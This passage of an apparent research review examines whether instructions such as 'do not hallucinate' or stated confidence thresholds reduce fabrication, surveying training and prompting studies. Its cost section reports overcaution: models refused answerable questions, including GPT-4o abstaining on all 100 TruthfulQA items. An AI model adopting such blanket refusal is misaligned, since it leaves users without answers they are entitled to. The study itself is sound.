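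Faithfulness can still help with factuality if the supplied claims are accurate. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B drafted answers to requests such as naming artists born in a given city, then checked its own claims by repeatedly questioning itself. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the final answers from the claims that passed. In those answers, 65.9 percent of the claims were true with the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and 86.0 percent with the trained version.

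The results show that preference training can make a model keep more strictly to the supplied text. But every scored prompt told the model to keep to the claims, so the scores don't show whether it did so because of the instruction or would have done so after training anyway.

### An instruction with a number in it

When a model has to answer from memory, "do not hallucinate" doesn't specify how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They propose stating the required confidence, t, with a scoring rule that rewards complying. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

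Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being correct. Its expected score for answering is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only if p is greater than t. Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is right 80 percent of the time expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70 percent, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which appears to be a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

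Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining.

The threshold changes from prompt to prompt, so a model that ignores it loses points. But none of these prompts rewards making something up, unlike "You hallucinate a lot". Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it responds correctly to every threshold.

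Without special training, models do not reliably abstain when their confidence is too low for the stated penalty or threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.5 to 0.99, depending on the penalty. They almost never abstained, even at the highest penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B did abstain more when the threshold rose or its confidence fell. But it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

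### Does abstaining mean obeying the number?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how easily an evaluation can mistake one for the other. The study gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" increased this to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points when it should have raised it, so the large increase was not evidence that the models were following the threshold.

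The models were responding to the option of not answering rather than to the threshold. In another test, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The threshold still made almost no difference to their decisions.

The same scoring rule can be used as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The developer doesn't have to know the model's chance of being right on each question, because the rewards and penalties reflect it on average.

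Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with Kalai's rule, and used the rule as the reward. Wrong answers became less common during training, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. In this report's terms, training produced an unconditional shift and hardly any instruction effect. Wu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and suggest that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

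### Leaving the threshold to software

They had better results when they took the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence c with each answer, and ordinary software withholds the answer if c is below the threshold. To find a suitable reward, Wu and colleagues averaged a rescaled version of the scoring rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives

R = 2c · v − c²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c = p. A model that is right 70 percent of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

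On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90 after training. Some of this improvement carried over to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, although the model was trained only on mathematics. Its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but it still answered only about 6 percent of the questions correctly.

This is useful evidence that training can connect a model's output to a signal about its own reliability. But it relies on software to enforce "do not hallucinate" rather than on the model to obey it, much as a program enforces an instruction to output valid JSON because the model might not follow it.

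Thresholds applied outside the model also have limits. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and used software to select which answers to show. At t = 0.5, this scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 models. But at t = 0.75, it did worse than never answering when the adjustment came from one set of questions and the test from another that included more obscure subjects.

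### Supervised training on thresholds

Moon also tried to train the decision to answer or abstain, in a design close to recipe B, using OLMo 3 7B and 2,276 trivia questions. When the prompt stated no rule, or told the model never to abstain, the training target was always an answer. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the target was an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right was high enough. A later version used four thresholds. The table shows how often each model answered and marks the thresholds that model had not seen in training.

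| Threshold in the prompt | Answered, trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Answered, trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% (unseen) | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% (unseen) | 5% (unseen) |

The model trained on two thresholds answered less often at 0.3 than at the stricter 0.5, so it had not learned what the number meant. The model trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold got stricter, and it scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. It still did not answer exactly the questions that its training rule called for. Moon trained the four-threshold model only once and on more examples than the two-threshold model, so the improvement may not be due to the extra thresholds alone.

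As the design intended, training did not make the model more cautious by default. With no rule in the prompt, the model trained on two thresholds abstained about 7 points less often than before. But an unrelated request for brevity switched off the caution that training had attached to the threshold. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." to prompts with a threshold of 0.75, the two-threshold model went from answering 1 percent of questions to more than 93 percent. The version trained on four thresholds also answered 93 percent.

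It is also unclear what signal the model had learned to use. When Moon trained a copy on labels based on what a different model knew, the copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the original. This suggests that OLMo had learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones it could answer itself. A replication with Qwen2.5-7B was more encouraging, though it was a single training run tested on 500 questions. Qwen beat constant abstention at the unseen threshold of 0.75, and labels based on its own knowledge worked slightly better than labels based on another model's.

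### A moving target

A further difficulty with reinforcement learning is that the model's chance of being right changes during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with numerical answers, with a fixed penalty. The model was right on 70.1 percent of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

With a penalty 25 percent above the original break-even value, answering should at first have lost points on average. But within 40 training steps the model's accuracy passed 0.75, the new level needed to break even, and it kept answering 94 percent of the time. With a penalty four times the original break-even value, the model needed an accuracy of 0.90 to break even but reached only about 0.80, and it learned to abstain even on problems it had always solved. Because the penalty never varied within a run,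 this experiment tested general caution, not obedience, but it shows that a model can respond to its average accuracy instead of judging each question.

The same thing may make a single adjustable model hard to train. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained one model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but the model responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat an outside threshold at high penalties. A developer who needs only one level of caution may therefore do better to train that level in directly than to rely on an instruction.

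*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the opposite result. It says its method lets one model adjust to finely graded confidence targets without an outside decision system or later recalibration, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. If other groups can reproduce this, the earlier failures would be due to poor training methods rather than a basic obstacle to following a threshold.

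To attribute such a result to the instruction, researchers need to rule out that practice with abstention fully explains it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes a suitable control. Two groups of models train on the same questions, with the same varying thresholds in the prompt. For one group, the reward depends on the stated threshold. For the other, the reward always uses a threshold of 0.75, so the stated number doesn't affect which response earns more.

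## What do the pairs teach if something other than hallucination separates them?

Even if a developer designs the prompts so that the preference depends on whether "do not hallucinate" is present, training ties the phrase to whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. That difference may be length, hedging or another model's style rather than fabrication.

An extension of the toy model shows how length can account for most of what the pairs teach. Suppose the phrase adds u to a response's log-odds if the response is supported, and v for every unit of length it saves. In every training pair, the chosen response is supported and three units shorter, so the margin is m = u + 3v. With β = 1, each step adds η · w to u and 3 · η · w to v. When the margin reaches 2.2, u is 0.22 and v is 0.66, so length contributes 1.98 of the 2.2.

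Suppose the trained model must choose between a short fabrication and a supported answer three units longer, which were equally likely before training. The margin for the supported answer is 0.22 − 1.98 = −1.76, so the model picks it only 15 percent of the time. The factor of three is invented to represent any cue that a model learns more easily than fabrication. If the supported response were shorter in half of the pairs and longer in the other half, the updates to v would cancel and only u would grow.

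### A label that depends on the model

A developer can balance length because it can be measured from the text. Fabrication is harder to balance because whether a sentence is a guess depends on what the model has learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where is Benedict located?", whose answer is Hubbard County. A model that learned this in training can recall it. Google's PaLM 2-S offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so if it had written "Hubbard County", it would have been guessing. Training the model to prefer that answer would reward a guess, even though the answer is true.

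To sort questions by whether PaLM 2-S could answer them, they prompted it with each one using ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a question as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was true of 36 percent of the questions. The labels apply only to PaLM 2-S, so another model would need its own.

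Labels that ignore what the model knows teach the wrong behavior. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, some of them labeled "I don't know". For one copy, they put that label on the questions unfamiliar to the model. For another, they used it equally often but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity. The first copy abstained more as the test questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate on all of them.

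### Accurate answers that made a model less accurate

The obvious way to build pairs for factuality is to prefer a more accurate answer to a less accurate one. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with biographies in *FLAME*. They had Llama-2 7B write some biographies from memory and others with a retriever, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of 500 people and tested it, without the retriever, on 183 people. They graded the results with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into claims and checks each against Wikipedia.

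| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised training on answers from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised training on retrieval answers | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
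| DPO, retrieval answer preferred to answer from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval answers were much more accurate, yet training the model to prefer them produced the worst model in the table. It made 11 more false claims per biography than the supervised model it started from. Training on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by accuracy, helped modestly, raising the score by 3.7 points over supervised training and by 2.5 over the original model.

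Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that the retrieval answers contained facts the model did not know, so training encouraged it to produce unfamiliar information. Without a retriever at test time, the model could not learn to look things up, but it could learn to write as if it had. The claim counts fit this explanation. After DPO on the retrieval pairs, the model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with averages of about 35 in the retrieval answers and 36 in its own answers, so it did not simply copy the amount of detail it saw.

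The experiment does not separate the effect of unknown facts from that of other differences between the two kinds of answer, such as phrasing taken from the retrieved passages. A cleaner test would keep the style of the retrieval answers and delete only the facts the model doesn't know. Whatever the explanation, a developer who had included "do not hallucinate" in the prompts could have trained the model to hallucinate more in response to that phrase.

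### Forgetting, or learning to guess?

New facts do harm in supervised training too. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown questions in the training data and fitted a simple formula for accuracy on test questions, in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half of the data is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6, which falls to about 36.4 once the model has also learned the unknown half. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the drop in accuracy. The study left DPO to future work.

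When a model is fine-tuned on facts it doesn't know, the errors that follow seem to depend more on how realistic the new names are than on a learned habit of answering without knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in, and gave the places either realistic names like "Bergadena" or random codes. Both kinds of name rewarded the model for stating facts it had not known, so a habit of guessing should have developed either way. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real facts the model had known fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and by 2.1 with codes. After a million, it fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes.

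The new facts apparently interfered with stored facts about similar names. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized changes in the model's output during training, they cut the loss of known facts in their main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones.

This counts against the habit explanation only for questions that the model could answer before. Kang and colleagues found something like a habit on unfamiliar questions. In one experiment with four-option questions, the correct answer to every unfamiliar training example was B or C. The model then tended to pick B or C on unfamiliar test questions, while still favouring the right letter on familiar ones. They explain that a model that can't work out the individual answers lowers its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. On this account, a model trained on confident biographies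 of unfamiliar people would learn to write confident biographies of other people it doesn't know.

There are probably two harms, forgetting and guessing, and both could have contributed to the FLAME result. A penalty on drift might limit the forgetting, but reducing the guessing would require different preferred answers to the questions the model can't answer.

### Ranking the model's own answers

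Pairs from one model avoid much of this, because neither answer relies on outside facts. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of several hundred well-known people, and preferred whichever of two biographies had the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia. After DPO, the biographies averaged 3.8 false claims and 14.8 correct ones, compared with 12.2 and 13.8 for a supervised model. Human checkers also found a large improvement. The gain was much larger than in the FLAME pilot, perhaps partly because the people were better known.

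Tian and colleagues also tried labels that need no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that gave the most common answer as a score. This comes closer to measuring the model's own knowledge, although an error that the model repeats every time would get a perfect score. False claims fell further, to 2.9, but correct ones also fell, to 10.6.

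Even these pairs changed the style of the answers as well as their accuracy. The answers became plainer, with fewer casual phrases, and GPT-4 judged the model trained on Wikipedia-based labels less conversational than the supervised one on 77.5 percent of 40 questions. A developer who used such pairs to teach "do not hallucinate" might find that the phrase also makes a chatbot less conversational.

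Length is easier to rule out. In a larger experiment with Llama-2 70B, Lin and colleagues found that training on ordinary preference pairs, chosen for following instructions, made biographies 22 percent longer and raised the false claims in them from 26.8 to 35.0. Training on factuality pairs alone cut the false claims in answers to a set of factual requests from 29.0 to 19.0. Those answers also became 23 percent longer, so brevity can't explain the improvement. But this model lost about 59 percent of comparisons on general instructions against the one trained on ordinary preferences. Mixing both kinds of pair restored its ability to follow instructions but led to more false claims.

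Comparing whole biographies is also imprecise, since even the preferred one usually contains some false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence, then trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect ones of the rejected answer. This makes the training signal more precise if the sentence labels are right.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the two responses in a pair come from different models. They tested safety rather than hallucination, using DPO to train six models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters to resist harmful requests. They then counted how many of 100 such requests each model answered with a fully harmful response. The averages below are over the six models.

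| Source of the pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | 54% |
| Best and worst responses from eleven models, picked by a reward model | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | 14% |

With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues instead of safety, but they could not identify the cues. For one model, trained on pairs in which a human-chosen response was preferred to the model's own, they matched the responses for length and relevance and removed stray formatting. The rate of harmful responses was 51 percent before these changes and between 49 and 60 percent after them.

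Part of the gap may exist simply because nobody checked that GPT-4o's response to a given request was safer than the model's own. In the other two cases, the reward model made that comparison. Where a reward model chose the pairs, using only the model's own responses lowered the rate by 8 points on average, a much smaller difference.

The result also may not extend to truthfulness. Among the same models trained on general requests, those that learned from GPT-4o pairs averaged 52 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 46 percent for those that learned from their own responses. GPT-4o's answers might help correct the misconceptions covered by that test, so this doesn't contradict the FLAME result on biographies. An easily separable dataset is a reason for suspicion, and the low training loss it produces is not evidence that the model has learned the intended distinction.

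### When the preferred answer is the false one

Some preference data point in the wrong direction. People and automatic judges may prefer a fluent, confident answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a bare "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini label the responses in a public preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. They also added responses into which a model had inserted plausible errors. Their method, F-DPO, swaps the two responses whenever the preferred one is hallucinated and the other is factual. If the chosen response is then factual and the rejected one is not, the loss becomes

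−log σ(β · (m − λ))

where λ, which they set to 100, is an extra margin the model has to reach. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
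| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in four of these five models. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, swapping the bad pairs did little more than reverse that increase, and most of the further improvement came from the extra margin. Two smaller models were tested without trying the swap separately. One improved under F-DPO, but Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate rose from 9.8 percent before training to 11.6 percent.

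The extra margin works by keeping the weight on a pair high during training. With β = 0.1 and m = 2.2, for example, it raises the weight from 0.45 to more than 0.999. This could also make the chosen response more likely to lose probability, as in likelihood displacement, but the scores don't show whether that happened.

These gains seem to conflict with FLAME's findings, because the responses did not come from the models being trained. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the labels and the final scores, so some of the improvement may only be a better fit to that judge's scoring, although its scores correlated well with human ones (0.8). Qwen2.5-14B also improved from 50.0 to 58.5 percent on a TruthfulQA multiple-choice measure that doesn't use the judge. One plausible explanation for the conflict is that outside responses do less harm when the questions are about widely known facts than when they are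 about details of obscure people's lives, but neither experiment tests this.

### What wrong labels teach

Every automatic label makes mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a fraction ε of otherwise identical pairs has the chosen and rejected responses reversed at random. With β = 1, the average loss is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

which is smallest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. If the two answers were equally likely before training, 10 percent of wrong labels would limit the chance of the honest answer to 0.90, and 25 percent would limit it to 0.75. Random mistakes therefore weaken the lesson without changing its content, unless the model memorizes individual pairs.

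Systematic labelling mistakes change what the model learns. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination with human labels, mostly on dialogue and question answering with supplied text. GPT-4 agreed best with the human labels on average, scoring 0.74, while random labels would score between 0.50 and 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one dialogue dataset and 0.49 on another. Two other measures agreed with each other on two datasets because both labelled every response a hallucination.

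The measures also scored abstention differently. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which GPT-4 scored well and a measure of similarity to the source text scored poorly. If a developer used that similarity measure to build pairs, "I don't know" would keep ending up as the rejected response, and the model would learn to say it less when told "do not hallucinate".

Newer judges should make fewer such mistakes. But a judge that checks facts against the world still has no access to what the model in training has learned, so it would approve "Hubbard County" whether the model had recalled it or guessed it. Kang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models they trained to recognize correct answers. In the training data, every answer to an unfamiliar question was correct, and the reward models came to rate unfamiliar answers as correct in general, including false ones.

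### Three pairs for one question

An invented example combines these problems. A developer adds "do not hallucinate" to the question "Who designed the Marsh Lane footbridge?" The model has learned nothing about the bridge, but a reference book names Ellen Price as the designer.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | What the phrase could come to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked-up answer | "Ellen Price designed it, and it opened in 1931." | "Thomas Reed designed it, and it opened in 1928." | Sound well informed |
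| Abstention | "I don't know." | A paragraph about Thomas Reed and his bridge | Decline, or be brief |
| Hedge | "It may have been Thomas Reed, but I'm not sure." | "Thomas Reed designed it." | Sound unsure |

The looked-up answer is the only true one in the table, but it is the least useful for teaching restraint. Nothing inside the model favours Price over Reed, so the model can memorize the name, which won't help with other bridges, or learn what looked-up answers have in common. Pairs like this make more sense when the aim is to teach the facts themselves. *PretrainRL* (2026) uses them to train the model to prefer the true answer to wrong ones sampled from the model, during pretraining instead of afterwards.

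The rejected response in the abstention pair is a real fabrication, but the pair fits several rules equally well. To narrow them down, the developer could add questions that the model reliably answers and mark the direct answer as preferred over "I don't know". The model would then need its familiarity signal to predict the preference. The developer could also include some long abstentions, perhaps with advice on where to look for the answer, and some one-sentence fabrications.

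The responses in the hedging pair have the same content and differ only in confidence. The chosen response marks its guess as a guess instead of presenting it as fact, so it isn't a hallucination. But the pair never shows the model when to be sure, so it too needs a counterpart, in which the model is asked for the capital of France, the chosen response is "Paris" and the rejected one is "It may be Paris."

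### Telling the meanings apart

A developer can look for unwanted cues before training. If a classifier can pick the chosen response from its length alone, or from the text of the two responses without the question, the model probably can too. A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the data is good, since it would also fail if the labels were random.

After training, the most informative test questions are those where the possible meanings of "do not hallucinate" would lead to different behaviour. The table below shows the extreme case for a model trained on only one kind of pair. Lin and colleagues use the story request as an example of an instruction that doesn't call for facts.

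| Request, with the phrase added | Looked-up answers | Abstentions | Hedges | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | "Paris", with extra detail | "I don't know" | "Perhaps Paris" | "Paris" |
| The designer of an unfamiliar bridge | An invented name and date | "I don't know" | "Perhaps Thomas Reed" | "I don't know", or a guess marked as one |
| A story about a pig who goes to the moon | A story with more detail | A refusal | A hesitant story | An ordinary story |

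The developer should ask the same questions without "do not hallucinate". If the model says "Perhaps Paris" either way, it has learned to hedge regardless of the instruction. It is also worth trying "be brief" or "sound cautious" in place of the phrase. If either produces the same answers as "do not hallucinate", the model has probably learned to treat the two as synonyms.

To test for a length cue directly, the developer can compare the probabilities of a short fabrication and a long supported answer, with and without the phrase "do not hallucinate". If adding the phrase makes the fabrication more likely relative to the supported answer, the model has learned the wrong property, as in the example with u and v. In any test, the grader should be different from the one that labelled the training pairs, because otherwise the model may score well by repeating that grader's mistakes.

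## Do current models fabricate less when told not to, and at what cost?

Most of those checks require access to the training data or to the model's probabilities. Anyone who can send questions to a commercial model can run a simpler check by asking each question with and without an instruction against making things up, then counting the fabricated answers. Several studies have done something like this, but none includes a model released in 2026, so they are better evidence of what instructions can do than of how often today's models fabricate.

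The largest measured effects come from instructions that tell the model what to write when it doesn't know, such as "If you can't tell, say you don't know." "Do not hallucinate" forbids fabrication without offering an alternative, and a request for accuracy states a goal.

### Permission to abstain

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 on 50 questions. Ten came with a text that contained the answer. For the other 40, the right response was to abstain, because the text was missing or lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the user demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The instruction was a system prompt telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The paper describes this prompt but doesn't quote it, and Hintsanen did not try other wordings.

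| Model | Hallucinated, without instruction | Hallucinated, with instruction | Instruction effect | Answerable questions declined, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 44 points | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 38 points | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 30 points | 1 of 10 |

These effects are large, but the count includes answers that aren't clearly hallucinations. Ten of the 19 answers behind GPT-4o-mini's 38 percent were to the questions with contradictory sources. The model apparently picked one source and repeated it. That hides a disagreement the user should know about, but one of the supplied texts does support the answer. Without those ten questions, GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations fell from 9 in 40 to none. The instruction also worked when the question demanded a confident answer. GPT-4o-mini fabricated answers to these questions five times out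 of ten without the instruction and never with it.

Hintsanen mainly proposed combining the instruction with a software gate. The gate compares three answers to the same question, checks whether the answer changes when the question is rephrased, and measures how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, and the gate withholds the answer if the average is below 0.45. With the gate alone, hallucination rates were 18 to 24 percent, mostly because a model that consistently repeats one of two conflicting sources looks reliable. With the gate and the instruction together, the rate was 0 percent for the two GPT-4o models and 4 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The instruction alone did just as well for the GPT-4o models. The combination takes about 22 calls to the model per question.

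A much larger study also found that a system prompt helps. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Many of the questions have no good answer as asked, such as when George Orwell wrote "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer". Their long system prompt tells the model not to guess when there is too little evidence, but to respond "I don't know". It also tells the model to ask for clarification if a question is vague or rests on a false assumption. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should. (A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.)

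Some of this improvement may come from how closely the prompt matches the grading. The judge, another language model, counted a response as an abstention if it requested clarification or corrected an assumption, as the prompt instructs. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but unlikely to fix what they see as models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

Both studies mostly test whether a model detects that a question or its supplied text is deficient. They provide less evidence about well-posed questions whose answers the model never learned, such as the population of Tiztoutine. For those, the model can rely only on its internal signals.

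### Which words carry the effect?

A warning can help even if it doesn't give the model the option not to answer. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models clinical material containing made-up medical terms. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a single misleading phrase could produce a confident and entirely wrong answer. By default, the models hallucinated in 50 to 82.7 percent of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). The rate for GPT-4o, released in 2024, fell from 53 to 23 percent when the researchers added one line cautioning that the input could contain inaccuracies.

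Here the falsehood comes from the supplied text, so an instruction to keep to that text, like the one in Apple's mail prompt, could make things worse. The caution identified which part of the prompt GPT-4o should doubt, whereas "do not hallucinate" doesn't and could lead a model to accept whatever the user has written.

Requests for accuracy have been harder to evaluate. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song et al., 2026) tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One system prompt asked for factually accurate answers, even if that meant disagreeing with the user or admitting uncertainty. The other asked the model to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The study combined each prompt with every possible mix of four kinds of user pressure, such as insults or a demand that the model accept the user's version of reality. It applied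 the resulting 32 versions (2 × 2⁴) to about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese.

All six models were more accurate with the truthful prompt than with the pleasing one. An and colleagues estimate the effect with a logistic regression that codes the two system prompts as −1 and +1, so switching prompts changes the log-odds of a correct answer by twice the coefficient. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficient has a magnitude of 0.577, so the truthful prompt multiplied the odds by e^(2 × 0.577), or about 3.2. If the model answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the truthful prompt, it would answer about 86 percent correctly with the pleasing one. The odds ratio was about 1.6 for Qwen3-Max, between 4 and 10 for three smaller Qwen3 models, and about 50 for GPT-5. These are averages over all the combinations of user pressure, so they may not apply to an ordinary, polite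 question.

The results show that a system prompt can strongly affect the accuracy of a fairly recent model. But there was no neutral system prompt, so the whole difference could come from the pleasing prompt making the models worse. Choosing a wrong option is also different from inventing a fact. Replies without a valid option counted as wrong, so a model that followed the truthful prompt's advice and only said it was uncertain would have lost accuracy.

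Even comparing "do not hallucinate" with no instruction doesn't isolate the effect of its meaning, because any change to a prompt can change the output. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) measured how far each model's hallucination rate with each style of prompt was from that model's average across styles. For the median model, the distance was 7.9 points. If there were only two prompts, that would put their rates about 16 points apart. The models were older ones such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and the prompts differed by much more than one sentence, but the result is still a reason to include a control.

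A suitable control would be an irrelevant command of the same length, such as "Do not rhyme." Almost any answer to a factual question already obeys it, so the difference in fabrication rate between this command and "Do not hallucinate." would measure the effect of the phrase itself. Adding "Say 'I don't know' if necessary" to each command would then show the effect of permission. If the two commands worked equally well with permission, the word "hallucinate" would be adding nothing to it.

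Hintsanen et al., Kirichenko et al. and An et al. did not include such a control, and none of them tested "do not hallucinate" on its own. Judging by the available comparisons, permission to abstain is probably the main cause of the large effects, though I have little confidence in this. For instance, Moon's small models responded to the option of replying "I abstain" but not to the confidence threshold beside it.

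### What the instruction costs

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined to answer one of the ten questions that were answerable from the text. With so few questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true rate is under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Hintsanen acknowledges that the study needs repeating on a larger scale.

The trade-off also depends on how many questions are answerable. In Hintsanen's study, 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention. The instruction prevented GPT-4o-mini from fabricating on 19 of those, and it lost one good answer on the other 10. If 95 of every 100 questions were answerable and the model behaved the same way, the instruction would prevent about 2.4 fabrications and block 9.5 good answers, or about four good answers lost for each fabrication avoided. That might be acceptable in a hospital but would annoy most users of a search engine.

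Kirichenko and colleagues report that their system prompt did not significantly reduce precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. But precision can stay high even when needless refusals rise. For example, a model that abstains on 66 of 100 unanswerable questions and 4 of 100 answerable ones has a precision of 66/70, or 94 percent. If a prompt raises these numbers to 85 and 8, precision only drops to 91 percent, although the model now refuses twice as many answerable questions.

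The most severe loss appears in a second test by Hintsanen, which used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no accompanying text. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. The study scores every abstention as correct because the models were given no evidence. But GPT-4o presumably knew many of the answers, and a user who wanted them would have received nothing, as with the useless model in the earlier example.

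The same test had a reported hallucination rate of 100 out of 100 questions without the instruction, but this is misleading because the scoring counted correct answers as hallucinations. It apparently counted a plain "I don't know" as one too, since it exempted only replies that began with the word "abstain".

### Should a model always behave this way?

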